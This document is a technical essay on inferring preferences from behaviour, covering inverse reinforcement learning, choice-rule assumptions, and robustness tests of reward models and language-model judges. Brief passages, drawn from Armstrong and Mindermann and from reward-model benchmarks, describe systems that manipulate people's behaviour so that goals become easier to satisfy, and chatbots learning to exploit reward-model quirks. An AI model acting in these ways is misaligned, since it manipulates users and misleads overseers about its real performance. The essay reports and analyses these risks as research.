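Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from actions. It looks for a reward function that would explain someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and works out how to act. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project as the largest published application of IRL they know of. The project used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic,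 distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

The usual model divides a task into states, such as positions on a map, and actions that lead from one state to another. The value of an action includes what it leads to:

value of action = immediate reward + discount factor × expected value of next state

The discount factor is lower for people who care less about the future. People don't always take the most valuable action, so IRL also needs a choice rule that turns values into actions. A common rule is noisy rationality:

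log-odds of choosing A over B = (value of A − value of B) / noise

This is the Bradley–Terry model with values in place of scores. The choice rule matters because it determines whether an action is treated as a mistake or as evidence of a preference. If someone misses a train, a rule that assumes good planning suggests that they didn't much want to catch it, while a rule that allows for forgetfulness doesn't.

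### Autoplay and the search page

Suppose a video service offers someone entertainment or a lecture. Under autoplay, the entertainment starts unless they pick the lecture, and they watch the entertainment 80% of the time. On a search page that shows both, they pick the entertainment 30% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the entertainment are 1.386 under autoplay and −0.847 on the search page, a difference of 2.23.

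Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that suits this case:

log-odds of entertainment = default + attention × (value of entertainment − value of lecture)

The default is any pull towards an option that doesn't depend on how good it is. Attention is how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, and it is zero for someone who doesn't compare the options at all. With attention set to 1, all of these explanations fit the data perfectly:

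| Explanation | Default, autoplay | Default, search | Value difference, autoplay | Value difference, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay pushes people towards entertainment | 2.23 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| The person wants something different in each context | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| The search page pushes people towards lectures | 0 | −2.23 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Autoplay pushes, and the person's wishes also change | 1.50 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.85 |

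The person prefers lectures in both contexts in the first row and entertainment in both in the third. A drop in attention alone can't explain the rise from 30% to 80%, because it could raise the figure to at most 50%. But if attention is zero under autoplay, a default of 1.39 produces the 80% whatever the person prefers.

Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Recording more choices of the same kind therefore doesn't help identify a person's values.

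### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that we can't infer people's preferences from their actions just by choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do. They call whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all their biases, a "planner". A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

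Any reward function fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores goals and just produces the observed actions. Three absurd explanations would predict everything the video-watcher does:

- They want nothing, and their planner produces these actions regardless.
- Their only goal in each situation is to do exactly what they do, and they always take the most rewarding action.
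- Their only goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always take the least rewarding action.

Favoring simple explanations does not rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so any pair that fits already contains a description of the policy and can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. Each absurd explanation is that shortest description plus a few lines of code, so all three are among the simplest explanations that fit.

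A sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Suppose a person values lectures, but autoplay leads them to act against that preference. Reversing the sign of every reward gives a model of a person who hates lectures, and this model predicts the same behaviour if its planner reverses the signs back before acting. The reversal takes very little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

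The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of detail to describe. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods in one experiment, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the absurd ones, so we still can't identify it by its simplicity.

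People can judge what others want, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, a very confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help show which she wants, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people think.

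### Assumptions about how people choose

Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the absurd explanations by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. This works well if mistakes are random, but a repeated mistake counts as a preference, so the 80% under autoplay would count as evidence that people like entertainment.

A less rigid approach is to list the likely biases and estimate them together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models. Its choice rule allows for imprecise decisions, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. Bayesian inference then finds the combinations of preferences and biases that best explain the choices, given prior beliefs about both. When several combinations fit, the estimated preferences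 are suitably uncertain. However, the estimates can depend heavily on the prior. An analyst who assumes full attention and no default on the search page, and is sure that autoplay's default never exceeds 1, will attribute at least 1.23 of the 2.23 to a change in wishes, and the 80% and 30% figures cannot be used to show that this is wrong.

#### Teaching people the goal

Researchers can test a choice rule directly if they already know the goal. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used a delivery game to test whether people compare routes by total points or by regret, which is how far a route falls short of the best possible play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same game.

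On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average loss was 0.62 for the model that adds up points and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means that on a typical comparison, the points model gave the choice people actually made a probability of 54%, the regret model gave it 57%, and random guessing gave it 50%. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

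The choice rule can also change what a system learns to do. Suppose every step on the way to a destination loses one point. If every step earned a point instead, the difference in points between two routes of equal length would stay the same, so a model that adds up points would predict the same choices between those routes in both games. But the best strategy in the second game is to never arrive. Knox and colleagues found that the adding model performed catastrophically in such games until they added a workaround. With the workaround and enough data, both models learned nearly optimal behaviour.

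Later work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the rule people use to choose between routes. They changed the question, trained people, and displayed each route's total points or regret. The display brought choices close to those predicted by the corresponding model. It requires knowing the reward function in advance, so it shows that people's choices can be shifted but isn't a practical way to learn their preferences.

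#### Response times and gaze

Xing suggests measuring how people choose as well as what they choose. An even split between two answers may mean they are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small difference in value in both cases.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But when every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their share of wins, so it ranks B (64%) above A (60%).

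Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of this difference, but response times contained some. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. This may be partly because people look longer at what they are about to choose.

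Inferring how strong a preference is from how quickly someone chooses is risky with autoplay. In Xing's data, a quick choice suggests a large difference between the options, but someone who lets the next video start may be quick because they haven't compared anything. A company that relied on speed alone could mistake inattention for a strong preference. Knowing whether the person looked at the lecture at all would be more useful.

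### Watching the same person in several environments

Behaviour in one environment is ambiguous even if the choice rule is known, because people may choose something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose a person picks lectures 70% of the time, either because they have an exam coming up or because they enjoy lectures. If the exam is cancelled and they still pick lectures 70% of the time, they probably enjoy them. If the figure drops to 50%, the exam was the reason.

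Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved when a second environment is enough. They assume that people are noisily rational with a known level of noise, and that the observer knows how often people take each action in each state and what each action leads to. In a single environment, the observer can assign any long-run values to the states and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for behaviour observed in one environment. The theorem for two environments is:

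Suppose two people have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and their environments are value-distinguishing. Then either no reward function is consistent with both people's behaviour, or their behaviour determines the reward function up to an added constant.

Let γ be the discount factor and T(s′|s,a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, with a tilde for the second environment. The environments are value-distinguishing if

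w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. (The sums run over all next states s′.) Roughly speaking, the same actions must have different enough consequences in the two environments, or the two people must discount the future differently enough. If the environments barely meet the condition, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the reward function.

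The "two people" can be one person at different times. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about a single expert who adapts to a changing environment while keeping the same reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

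All these results require the reward function to stay the same, and they take the choice rule as given. In the autoplay case, suppose that each video has the same consequences in both contexts. No reward function can then produce both 80% and 30% under a fixed choice rule, so the company learns that the goal or the choice rule changed, or both, but not which. If it knows that the goal is fixed, the gap measures a change in how the person chooses. If it instead knows that the choice rule is fixed, with no defaults, the gap measures a change in what they want. Without either assumption, adding more environments doesn't help, because the goal and the choice rule could both change each time. A shift common to all items creates the same obstacle in DIF analysis.

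A well-chosen environment can make the necessary assumption more plausible. Suppose the company sometimes has autoplay queue up the lecture instead, and the person then watches entertainment 40% of the time, a log-odds of −0.41. If autoplay pushes equally hard towards whichever video comes next, the average of the two autoplay log-odds is the value difference and half the distance between them is the default:

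value difference = (1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49

default = (1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = 0.90

On the search page the value difference was −0.85, so a change in wishes accounts for 1.34 of the original gap of 2.23 and the default accounts for 0.90 (the parts are rounded). This still assumes that the search page has no default of its own and that the person is fully attentive in both contexts. If attention is only 0.5 under autoplay, the value difference there is 0.98, not 0.49.

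The effect of a default may not always be an artifact. Part of it may come from the effort of clicking, which people may really prefer to avoid. A company should keep the effect of effort in its model if it wants to predict viewing, but remove it if it wants to know which video people value more.

### Options people did not consider

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the available options and what people knew about those options.

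*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger bag concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

This could explain the whole autoplay gap without any change in preferences or any default in the choice rule. Suppose the person picks entertainment 30% of the time whenever they notice the lecture, and always watches it when they don't. If they notice the lecture with probability q under autoplay, then

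0.30q + (1 − q) = 0.80

which gives q = 0.29. They would only have to overlook the lecture about 71% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues simulated errors about which options a person was choosing from, using small grid worlds where a robot had to infer how much the person disliked lava. The median loss in the robot's later performance was zero for every type of error. They also proved that the losses average out to zero if the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options and each set is equally likely to be the real one. The worst cases occurred when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person, and the real and assumed sets each contained options that the other lacked. In the most extreme of these, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's real preference.

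Researchers can't easily find out which options people considered. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) points out that the options people say they considered may just be the ones they like. If researchers treat the set of considered options as unknown, they have to allow for every possible subset, and a page with 20 videos has more than a million. The paper proposes using people's past choices as a substitute. For autoplay, though, having watched lectures before wouldn't show that someone noticed tonight's lecture. The company could instead show both options clearly and require a choice, but this would create a new context.

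### Hypothetical and actual choices

Economists have long compared what people say they would choose with what they actually buy. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combines hypothetical choices that 4,747 Californian households made between petrol, electric and other vehicles in 1993 with 607 vehicle purchases from roughly the next 15 months.

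The survey answers and the actual purchases both had weaknesses. People might choose an electric car in a survey to show support for clean air without being willing to pay for one, and models based only on the survey gave implausible forecasts. The purchase data included little information about electric cars, which were not yet widely available. Many attributes of real cars also vary together, which makes it hard to tell which ones buyers care about. The researchers also didn't know which of 689 categories of vehicle each household had considered. They therefore used a joint model, in which actual purchases helped set the scale and the survey supplied information about new kinds of car.

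Many studies using methods like the Swait–Louviere test have found the same average weights in hypothetical and actual choices, apart from scale. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, show that similar averages can hide large differences between people. They compared supermarket purchases of frozen pizza with hypothetical choices between pizza delivery services. In the hypothetical choices, more people decided almost entirely on one or two attributes, and more chose nearly at random. Differences in scale didn't explain this. The products and samples also differed, so the hypothetical setting may not be the only cause.

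These results matter for chatbots because annotators usually aren't affected by the answer they choose. A reward model could get the average preference right and still be wrong about how much people's preferences differ, which would be a problem for personalisation.

### Automatic and deliberate behaviour

People also put more thought into some actions than others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones, so algorithms trained on automatic behaviour may learn prejudices that people would not endorse. They found evidence for this in a laboratory experiment.

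The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but decide more deliberately whom to add as a friend. The News Feed algorithm favoured posts from people's own group. For example, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends. The researchers found no detectable bias in the algorithm that suggests new friends. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the laboratory experiment is better evidence that automatic behaviour causes the bias.

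It is another normative assumption that the deliberate choice is the true preference. This is plausible for prejudices that people disown, but less plausible for entertainment, since someone may choose a lecture on the search page because they feel they ought to watch it.

The assumption becomes more important when a system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that use manipulative advertisements to get people to buy products, then conclude from the purchases that people like them. They show that a system may gain by changing people's behaviour even if it thinks the new behaviour is very unlikely to reflect what people want, because it can steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. A video service that treats viewing under autoplay as a preference would have a similar incentive to turn autoplay on everywhere.

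## Testing a reward model across contexts

The reward model that developers use to train a chatbot can pass on artifacts in people's choices and add its own. For example, it might give an answer a lower score because of an extra space before each comma.

One test is whether a reward model trained on choices from one context predicts people's choices in another. A separate test is whether the model's scores change when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes. A model trained on wide-screen choices could give the same scores when the input is reworded and still be wrong about what people choose in the narrow window.

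### Cross-testing models between contexts

Suppose the company has people judge the same pairs of answers in both interfaces, with different people randomly assigned to each. It keeps some pairs for testing, with 2,000 choices per interface, and trains one reward model on the remaining choices from each interface. It then tests both models on both sets of test choices:

| Trained on | Accuracy on wide-screen choices | Accuracy on narrow-window choices |
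|---|---|---|
| Wide-screen choices | 74% | 69% |
| Narrow-window choices | 69% | 74% |

Comparing models on the same choices helps interpret the wide-trained model's fall from 74% to 69% on narrow-window choices. The narrow-trained model scores 74% on those choices, so they can't be so noisy that no model could score above 69%.

Part of the five-point loss would occur without any change of interface, because the two models learned from different people and started from different random seeds (the numbers that set a model's initial state and the order of its training data). To measure this part, the company trains another model on narrow-window choices, using new annotators and a new seed. Suppose it gets 73% on the same test choices. Resampling then accounts for one point of the loss, and the interface for the other four. The company should repeat the resampling perhaps 20 times. If the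 losses range from zero to two points, resampling alone is unlikely to explain a loss of five. The five-point gap is also subject to sampling error in the test, with a standard error of about one point if the wide-trained and narrow-trained models disagree on 20% of the 2,000 choices.

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so multiplying all the scores by a constant never changes it. To see a change of scale, the company needs the average loss, which also penalises overconfidence. On the narrow-window test choices, it might find:

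| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Trained on narrow-window choices | 0.52 |
| The same, with new annotators and seed | 0.53 |
| Trained on wide-screen choices, scores multiplied by 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Trained on wide-screen choices | 0.61 |

The company picks the multiplier that works best on a separate set of narrow-window choices. For two answers whose scores differ by 1, this multiplier lowers the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring one from 73% to 65%. Rescaling removes 0.03 of the 0.08 loss that resampling doesn't explain. The other 0.05 comes from pairs that the wide-trained model gets wrong in the narrow window, whatever the scale.

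A multiplier below 1 can mean that choices in the new context are noisier, as a smaller scale parameter can in a choice model. It can also mean that the scores are partly wrong for that context, so the model should be less confident in them. Here each model reaches 74% in its own context, so the narrow-window choices are probably not much noisier.

To find the pairs responsible, the company can collect about 100 choices per interface on some of the test pairs. Suppose the rescaled model predicts that 65% of people will choose the longer answer in one pair in the narrow window, but only 45% do. The residual is about −0.8 in log-odds. Some of this may be an error that the model also makes on the wide screen. If it predicts 73% there and 60% of people choose the longer answer, the wide-screen residual is about −0.6. The remaining −0.2 is specific to the narrow window and is within sampling error.

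Subtracting the wide-screen residuals in this way makes the analysis similar to a differential item functioning (DIF) test, with the model's score in place of the matching score. If the remaining residuals are largest where the narrow window hides the end of an answer, the layout is the likely cause. The four-point loss alone shows that people answered differently, but it isn't enough to conclude that their preferences changed.

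Published cross-tests usually change the input as well. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on pairs of English answers from Reddit and tested them on pairs that software had translated into Korean, Thai or Chinese. Averaged over three forums and three languages, these models picked the preferred answer 62% of the time, compared with 66% for models trained on translated pairs. The four-point gap can't reflect a difference in preferences, because the translated pairs kept the Reddit users' preferences about the originals. The models were worse at judging text in the other languages. The company avoids this problem by showing the same pairs in both interfaces.

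In another of their tests, models trained on ratings of short fragments of arguments had to score whole student essays. These models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.52, compared with 0.86 for models trained on essays. The drop has at least two possible causes. Graders may well value different things in an essay than in a fragment, and the essays were longer than anything the models trained on fragments had learned to score.

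### Treating the model as a rater

The other check is whether scores move when they shouldn't, and analysts can run it with the methods they use on human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol, who had nine language models rate hate speech on ten items, provide the most detailed example. They built a scale from the models' ratings alone and also placed the models on the human scale. To do the latter, they used Kennedy and colleagues' Rasch model, fixed each comment's score and each item's difficulty at the values estimated from people, and estimated how severe each model was.

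All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation of 0.52).

Using a single severity per model assumes that each model is equally strict on every item. To test this, Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate adjustment for each combination of model and item. They found that 30 of the 90 adjustments were significant. They don't state the significance level, but even at 10%, chance alone would produce only about nine.

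Every model applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than its general severity predicted, and most applied the labels for dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than predicted. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe items more literally than people do.

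They then reversed the order of the questions, putting genocide first and sentiment last. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of giving the next higher rating fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS, with the other two in between. For GPT-OSS, a rating that had a 50% chance in the original order would have a 35% chance in the reversed one. The printed version of the reversed prompt also omits an example from the question about dehumanisation, so the order was not quite the only change.

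This experiment avoids the main limitation of DIF analysis on people, where a shift common to every item could be either an artifact or a real change in what they want. The comments were the same in both orders, and a model retains nothing from earlier ratings, so the greater severity on all ten items must come from the prompt.

Asking about one item at a time mostly preserved the ranking of the models by severity (rank correlation of 0.85). But MiniMax's severity fell by 0.63, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.9. This drop was slightly larger than the largest effect of reversing the order.

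Differential rater functioning was also common. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 adjustments for the group that a comment targeted, and 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Human annotators' severity also varies with the target, so some of these gaps may come from the annotators.

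#### Small changes to the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat each wording of a judging prompt as if it were an item. They gave seven language models four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model is

P(rating of k or higher) = σ(discrimination × (quality − threshold for k))

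Each version has its own thresholds and its own discrimination, which works like a loading. The quality of the text or image being judged is the same for all four versions.

The judges rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images on 20 criteria in total. A judge passed on a criterion only if its inconsistency across the four versions was at most 0.10 and at least 70% of the variance in its quality estimates reflected real differences in quality. No judge passed on all the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an inconsistency of 0.03 when rating the helpfulness of chatbot responses but 1.08 when rating their complexity. On the image criteria, every judge had an inconsistency of at least 0.16.

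This measure of inconsistency can miss a shift that affects every rating equally. For each version of the prompt, Choi and colleagues group the texts that received the same rating and calculate how much their estimated quality varies. They then measure how much this figure changes between versions. If a typo lowered every rating by one point, and no rating was already at the bottom of the scale, the same texts would still be grouped together and the measured inconsistency would be zero. The shift would appear in the thresholds, so analysts who use this method should check those too.

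More explicit instructions often reduced inconsistency, but not always. Adding step-by-step reasoning to a detailed prompt lowered GPT-4o's inconsistency in judging the naturalness of dialogue from 0.10 to 0.01, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47. All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

#### Cases that are hard to judge

A model can rank answers roughly as people do and still have trouble with different cases than people do. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), 17 small open models and eight people rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a statistical model like Sachdeva and Boudol's to each group separately. They measured how far each summary's ratings on each quality fell from the statistical model's predictions,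 and treated large gaps as a sign that a case was hard to judge.

The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.37 for quality scores but only 0.09 for measures of difficulty. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

The correlation is probably weak partly because three to eight human ratings give a noisy estimate of how hard a case is. Comparing two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could go. The differences between qualities are more convincing because they average over many summaries. If a case counts as hard when its difficulty is above its group's median, 75% of consistency judgments were hard for the models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Checking a summary against its source may be particularly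 difficult for small models.

#### What carries over to reward models

These three studies tested language models that answer questions with ratings. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it has no question order to reverse or rating thresholds to check. The findings apply more directly to generative reward models, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses.

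The approach does carry over. An analyst can score many responses before and after a change that shouldn't matter, then fit

new score = shift + stretch × old score + residual

The shift corresponds to severity, the stretch to a loading, and the residuals to item-specific effects. A standard reward model gives the same input the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is almost no noise to subtract.

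Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any response in quotation marks. If both responses in a pair are quoted, the bonus cancels out and the model's choice stays the same. If only one is quoted, the difference between their scores changes by 0.5, which can reverse the choice. During training, a chatbot produces responses with and without quotation marks, so the bonus would teach it to add them. Analysts should therefore also test pairs in which only one response has changed.

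### Benchmarks that rewrite the input

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Some rewrites follow a template, such as adding a random web address or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or text that software has read aloud and transcribed again. Others target particular subjects, such as code or mathematics. The researchers tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench and counted how often each still scored the better response higher.

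All ten reward models became less accurate when the questions were rewritten, and under some rewrites they did worse than random guessing. In the original mathematics questions, the correct response always put its final answer in a box, while the wrong one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had partly been rewarding the box. Of the seven standard reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

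The fall in accuracy can understate how many choices changed. The accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat. At least 15.3% of its choices went from right to wrong, but others may have gone from wrong to right, so up to 28% could have changed in total.

Some of the rewrites may change which response people prefer. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. The comments don't change how either program runs, but a person might reasonably mark down code labeled bad. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of the automatic rewrites by hand. Asking people to choose again between the rewritten responses would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

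Later work extends the idea. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reproduces the benchmark to compare three training methods. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applies statistical tests to similar changes, such as adding a meaningless username after the instruction. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) looks for bias caused by text at the start of the input.

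*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress towards a goal described in words. It gives each model several paraphrases of the goal for the same recording and reports two measures of instability. The score crossing rate is the share of recordings that a model scores as a failure under one paraphrase and a success under another. The flip rate is the share of paraphrases that change the verdict from the one under the original wording. If, for every recording, one paraphrase in ten changes the verdict, the crossing rate is 100% but the flip rate is 10%. The crossing rate tends to rise with the number of paraphrases, so it is only comparable between tests that use the same number.

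### Why a stable model can still be wrong

A reward model would pass any test of stability if it gave every response the same score or had learned a consistent mistake. For example, a model that rewarded confident language regardless of accuracy might not change its scores when a test replaces letters with identical-looking ones or adds a web address.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* therefore measures accuracy separately, by comparing a model's average score over the paraphrases with a human score. This measure can't replace the test of stability either. If people say that a robot is halfway to its goal and a model gives 0.1 under one wording and 0.9 under another, the average of 0.5 matches the human score exactly.

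A panel of models used as judges can agree and still be wrong, because the models can share the same error, perhaps from learning on similar data. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the nine models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. These included dehumanisation and the overall label "hate speech", which the models treated differently from how people did.

A stability test needs a second test that uses changes that should affect the score. For example, changing "take two tablets" to "take twenty tablets" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases, but it should change a good reward model's score a lot.

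### Training a model to ignore differences

Developers can also train a reward model to be stable. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training response and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

The training used only paraphrases, but it also made the model more robust to the other rewrites:

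| Subject | Standard model, original → rewritten | Paraphrase-trained model, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model was more accurate on rewritten inputs in three of the four subjects, but less accurate on the original inputs in all four. On safety, its accuracy dropped less from original to rewritten inputs (5.8 points instead of 9.2), but it was less accurate on both. Looking only at the size of the drop would therefore make this result seem like an improvement.

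Wu and colleagues also used the two models to choose among a chatbot's responses. A language model acting as judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide a stronger test.

A penalty like this is safe only if the two versions deserve the same score. Suppose the company gives its reward model the interface a person used as an input, but penalises differences between an answer's scores in the two interfaces in the same way. People rate a long answer 5 on the wide screen and 4 in the narrow window. The scores that minimise the total loss are 4.52 and 4.48. In general, a penalty of strength α shrinks the gap to 1/(1 + 2α) of its original size, which is 1/21 here. The penalty shrinks the gap by the same amount whether people in the narrow window wanted a shorter answer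 or the layout misled them.

Wu and Choudhury use a different method. They train one part of the model to identify which of the two contexts a text comes from, using the model's internal representation of the text. Training also changes that representation until this part can no longer distinguish the contexts, while another part learns preferences from the first context. On the translated Reddit answers, this raised accuracy from 62% to 66%, level with models trained on translations. On the essays, it raised the correlation only from 0.52 to 0.58, far short of the 0.86 for models trained on essays.

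They also prove a limit on the error:

error in new context ≤ error in old context + (K/2) × distance between the contexts

Here K limits how steeply the reward model's score can change, and the distance measures how much the prompts and responses differ between contexts. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies in both contexts. The company shows the same pairs in both interfaces, so the distance is zero and the formula predicts no loss. But the model trained on choices from the wide window still loses four points in the narrow window, beyond the effect of resampling, because people choose differently there, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

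The choice of features to ignore raises the same problem. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with features that they consider shortcuts. Their model averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard model, and the correlations of its scores with length, tone and flattery of the user fell almost to zero.

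Penalizing flattery is easy to justify, since few people would defend a preference for it on reflection. Length is harder to penalize because participants in the PRISM dataset rewarded longer answers more than any other feature measured, and some of them may have wanted the extra detail. The features that Ye and colleagues extract for their penalty also include creativity and helpfulness, which many developers would want a reward model to reward. Better benchmark accuracy doesn't settle whether a feature should be penalized, because the benchmark reflects its designers' view of which response is better.

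### When human and model scores can be compared

The same score can mean different things for a person and a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurement invariance is a necessary condition for comparing such scores. Its example is a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in their answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%. The same answer is therefore much weaker evidence of open-mindedness from GPT-4 than from a person, if it is evidence of that at all.

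Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the example. A loading describes how answers vary across a population, and it is debatable whether 100 runs of one model are a population, because the runs may differ only through random sampling and not in personality, the way people do.

Reward models largely avoid this difficulty because the units can be responses instead of people or models. Both people and the reward model can judge the same 500 responses, which really do differ in quality. What an analyst may then compare depends on the claim:

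| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model ranks responses much as people do | Both sets of scores reflect the same quality |
| The model exaggerates the gap between two responses | A common unit as well, set using other responses |
| The model is too generous to medical answers | Also some anchor responses that people and the model are assumed to score alike |

No test can show that a standard reward model scores everything too high, because adding a constant to all its scores changes none of its predictions.

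Choi and colleagues compare judges with people by fitting their model to each separately and measuring the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. They interpret some large distances as a sign that a judge is too lenient or too strict. But each fit centres quality near zero, so if a judge gave every text one point more than people did, the two distributions would look much the same. Detecting the difference would require holding the quality of some texts fixed across both fits.

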